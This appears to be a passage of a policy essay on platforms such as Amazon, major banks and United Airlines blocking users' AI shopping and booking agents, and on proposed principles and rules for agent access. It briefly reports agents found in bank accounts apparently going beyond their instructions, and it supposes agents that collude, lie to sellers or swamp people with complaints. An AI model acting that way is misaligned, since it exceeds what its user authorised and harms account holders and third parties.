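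The lawsuit continues. On 1 December the trial court cut parts of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling concerned only a temporary ban under anti-hacking law. It didn't oblige Amazon to let agents in, and a platform may still be able to sue over its terms of service.

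Amazon then blocked Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) broke the news on 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse's launch. Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse out of its shop. It complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and might retain customers' information, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

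If Amazon is right about the passwords, the block protects account holders, though from a risk they had chosen to take. Amazon's reported complaints don't concern other shoppers. The block also helps Amazon's own business, which includes advertising and shopping agents. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* notes that, according to Amazon, its own agent for buying from other sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon is therefore asking Meta to follow a rule it says it follows itself, but that rule lets the shop rather than the shopper decide whether an agent may enter.

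### Banks and an airline

Banks have a better claim to be protecting the account holder, because a mistaken transfer can cost her far more than buying the wrong shoes. On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank wouldn't admit "just any outside agent" because of the risk to clients and to JPMorgan, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*. The next day, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America said his bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account. Bank of America is also limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who would be liable for their payments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

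On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, some of them apparently going beyond their instructions. Many of the customers had handed over their passwords. Neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that anyone had lost money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

The banks also have their own money to protect. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that agents could move idle savings to accounts that pay more. Someone with $10,000 earning 0.1 per cent would gain $390 a year by moving it to an account paying 4 per cent. A complete block protects her from a bad transfer but also prevents this good one. Such transfers would have little effect on the bank's other customers unless so many agents moved deposits at once that the bank ran short of cheap funding.

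Read-only access separates the customer's interest from the bank's. Citi offers it through approved services, and the brokerage Charles Schwab is developing a version. An agent with read-only access could find a better rate and tell the customer, who would then move her money herself.

United Airlines announced on 11 November that it was banning personal agents from making reservations, directly or through travel agencies, although travellers can still use AI to search for flights. United cited the risks of shared passwords and unintended purchases, as well as rules that require a human to confirm at check-in that bags contain nothing forbidden, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

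The last reason justifies keeping agents away from check-in, but it doesn't apply to booking. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that United wanted to avoid another powerful intermediary and the expense of a surge in automated searches. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* reports that JetBlue's president said airlines partly feared AI intermediaries would eventually want payment, and that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, confirmed this. Other airlines have chosen differently. Southwest, for example, lets ChatGPT users see its flights.

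United's stated reasons for the ban concern the agent's own user and the regulations. It does not argue that agents tie up seats that other passengers want. The ban might still benefit bystanders, but only by accident, and United could lift it as soon as a provider offered good enough terms.

### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that societies should settle these questions publicly before companies settle them in private. They propose three principles.

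*Delegation* means that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent acting for her. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, because blocking the relative blocks the patient's own authority. Using an agent differs from lending an account to a friend, which a platform might argue it can forbid. The friend gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas the agent was never a potential customer and in this respect is more like the user's choice of browser.

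For transparency, platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and show that somebody authorised them. If a person could visit a site anonymously, her agent should be able to prove that it has a user without naming her.

*Proportional restriction* means a platform may restrict agents only to deal with concrete risks. The restriction must serve its stated aim, be the mildest measure that achieves it, and not do more harm than good. Acceptable grounds include server load, fraud, safety and the privacy of third parties. Protecting a company's competitive position is probably not acceptable, and protecting its advertising revenue may not be either.

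By these standards, Muse should identify itself to Amazon, and Amazon should then admit it unless Amazon can show a specific danger. Banks could justify a ban on transfers more easily than a ban on reading a balance. United could charge for excessive searches and require a person to do the check-in, so a ban on all bookings would probably fail the test of necessity. Wikipedia is a harder case. In March 2026, the volunteers who run it banned an AI agent that had been editing and creating pages. Pattison and colleagues approve of the ban because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the people who review edits.

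Part of their case for access is that agents could expand users' power as a group by finding grievances that many people share, comparing the standard terms that hardly anyone reads, and coordinating complaints or departures. If a phone company wrongly charges 20,000 customers $3 each, no single customer has much reason to fight over it, but their agents could notice the pattern and claim back the $60,000. The agents would need to see the bills, so a company that shuts them out also protects itself from organised customers.

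Pattison and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but don't test it, and they acknowledge that agents might also collude or fail together. Users would hold the power, and they could use it over other people. For example, agents that can organise a claim against a phone company could also organise a thousand complaints against one landlady.

### A bot that holds seats other people want

The three principles concern a user, her agent and a platform, so a dispute with a fourth party is a good test of them. Suppose four flights have 30 cheap seats each, and the airline lets anyone hold a seat for a day without paying. Forty travellers each want to take one flight, and each traveller's agent holds a seat on three of them while the traveller decides. All 120 cheap seats are now on hold, although these travellers will use at most 40, and anyone else who looks that day finds none available.

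Delegation supports allowing the holds, because any of the forty people could have held three seats by hand. Transparency lets the airline see that agents placed the holds, but it doesn't free any seats. Any case for limiting the holds therefore depends on proportional restriction, and the grounds that Pattison and colleagues list don't include fair access to scarce things. The holds aren't fraudulent or unlawful, and 120 requests won't strain a server.

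The list isn't meant to be complete, however, and their definition of a concrete risk lets a platform rely on evidence about a whole class of agents, so the airline wouldn't have to show that any single hold did harm. It could allow each traveller one hold at a time, which would immediately release 80 seats. This limit is milder than a ban on agents, and it fits their condition that an agent should obey the limits that bind its user.

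But the principles only permit the airline to do this. If it sells all its seats, it may not care who gets them, and the people who found no seats have no way to demand a limit. A fuller version of the principles would add that fair access is a legitimate ground for restriction, and that for some essential services, such as clinic appointments, the platform has a duty to provide it.

### Rules that would protect bystanders

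Different rules address different ways in which agents can harm other people, and each costs users something.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Agents identify themselves | Platforms can't tell agents from people, or one buyer from fifty | Less privacy, and platforms can block or overcharge them more easily |
| Limits on requests per person | Floods of calls, applications and complaints | Someone in urgent need can't try everywhere |
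| Lotteries in place of first come, first served | Races that the fastest agent wins | A wait for the draw, and no reward for planning ahead |
| A basic agent for everyone | People without agents lose to people with them | Taxes or fees, and pressure to use one |
| Duties to third parties, as in agency law | Lies and unauthorised commitments | Liability for what an agent does, and more requests for approval |

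Identification makes several of the others workable, because a limit per person does little if one person can pose as fifty. A credential could show that two requests come from the same user without revealing who she is. But identification alone could leave users worse off, because Amazon could block Muse more reliably if Muse identified itself. That is a good reason to pair identification with some right of access, as Pattison and colleagues do.

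Limits on requests would help most in cases like that of the 400 people who used agents to apply for all 40 available flats. If each person could apply for only ten, each flat would get about 100 applications instead of 400. Someone who applied for five by hand would then have about a one in twenty chance of getting a flat, instead of one in eighty. Laws on ticket bots already back up sellers' limits on purchases, but few places limit how often a person may apply or complain. A strict limit on complaints would be dangerous, since a tenant with ten real faults in her flat may need to report all ten.

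A lottery removes the advantage of speed, so each of the hundred diners would have the same 20 per cent chance of a table, with or without an agent. But entering a draw takes an agent no effort, and if 500 people's agents entered just in case, everyone's chance would fall to 4 per cent. To discourage this, the restaurant could bar winners from the next few draws if they don't turn up, a penalty that is the same for rich and poor diners.

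Krier proposes a basic agent for everyone, which would do more for people who never haggle than for diners competing for tables. Pattison and colleagues also mention a proposal to certify agents' abilities so that each deals only with agents of similar ability. This might suit two people haggling over a lamp, but it wouldn't help a tenant whose landlord is a large company, since she can't choose a landlord with a weaker agent.

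Agency law governs people who act for others, such as estate agents. Agents owe most of their duties, including loyalty, care and obedience, to the client they represent. Outsiders get narrower protection. In common-law countries, an agent who defrauds someone is generally liable even if the client ordered it, and an agent who claims authority they don't have is also liable. If a client lets others reasonably believe that the agent can make a deal, the client is usually bound by it.

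These duties would help someone who paid for a nonexistent phone because the seller's agent lied about it. However, nobody can sue software, so the law would have to hold the user or the provider liable. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could support choosing the user. If her agent's visit to a shop counts as hers, its lies there may too, although the court didn't decide that. A user who never saw the lie would think this unfair, and the provider that designed the agent could prevent such lies more easily. Dividing the liability would give both a reason to be careful.

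Even strict duties of this kind wouldn't help the manager's colleagues. Her agent didn't lie or exceed its authority, and agency law doesn't require anyone to leave a meeting room for others. The office needs a limit on bookings, which it can adopt without anyone's permission, just as a restaurant can introduce a draw.

A right of access for agents probably needs legislation. Pattison and colleagues think the FTC can't create one by itself, though it might treat *secret* blocking as deception. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on agents' access in June 2026. In the courts, the dispute has been between Amazon and Perplexity, and each says it is protecting customers. Shoppers without agents aren't a party to the case, and neither company has much reason to raise their interests.
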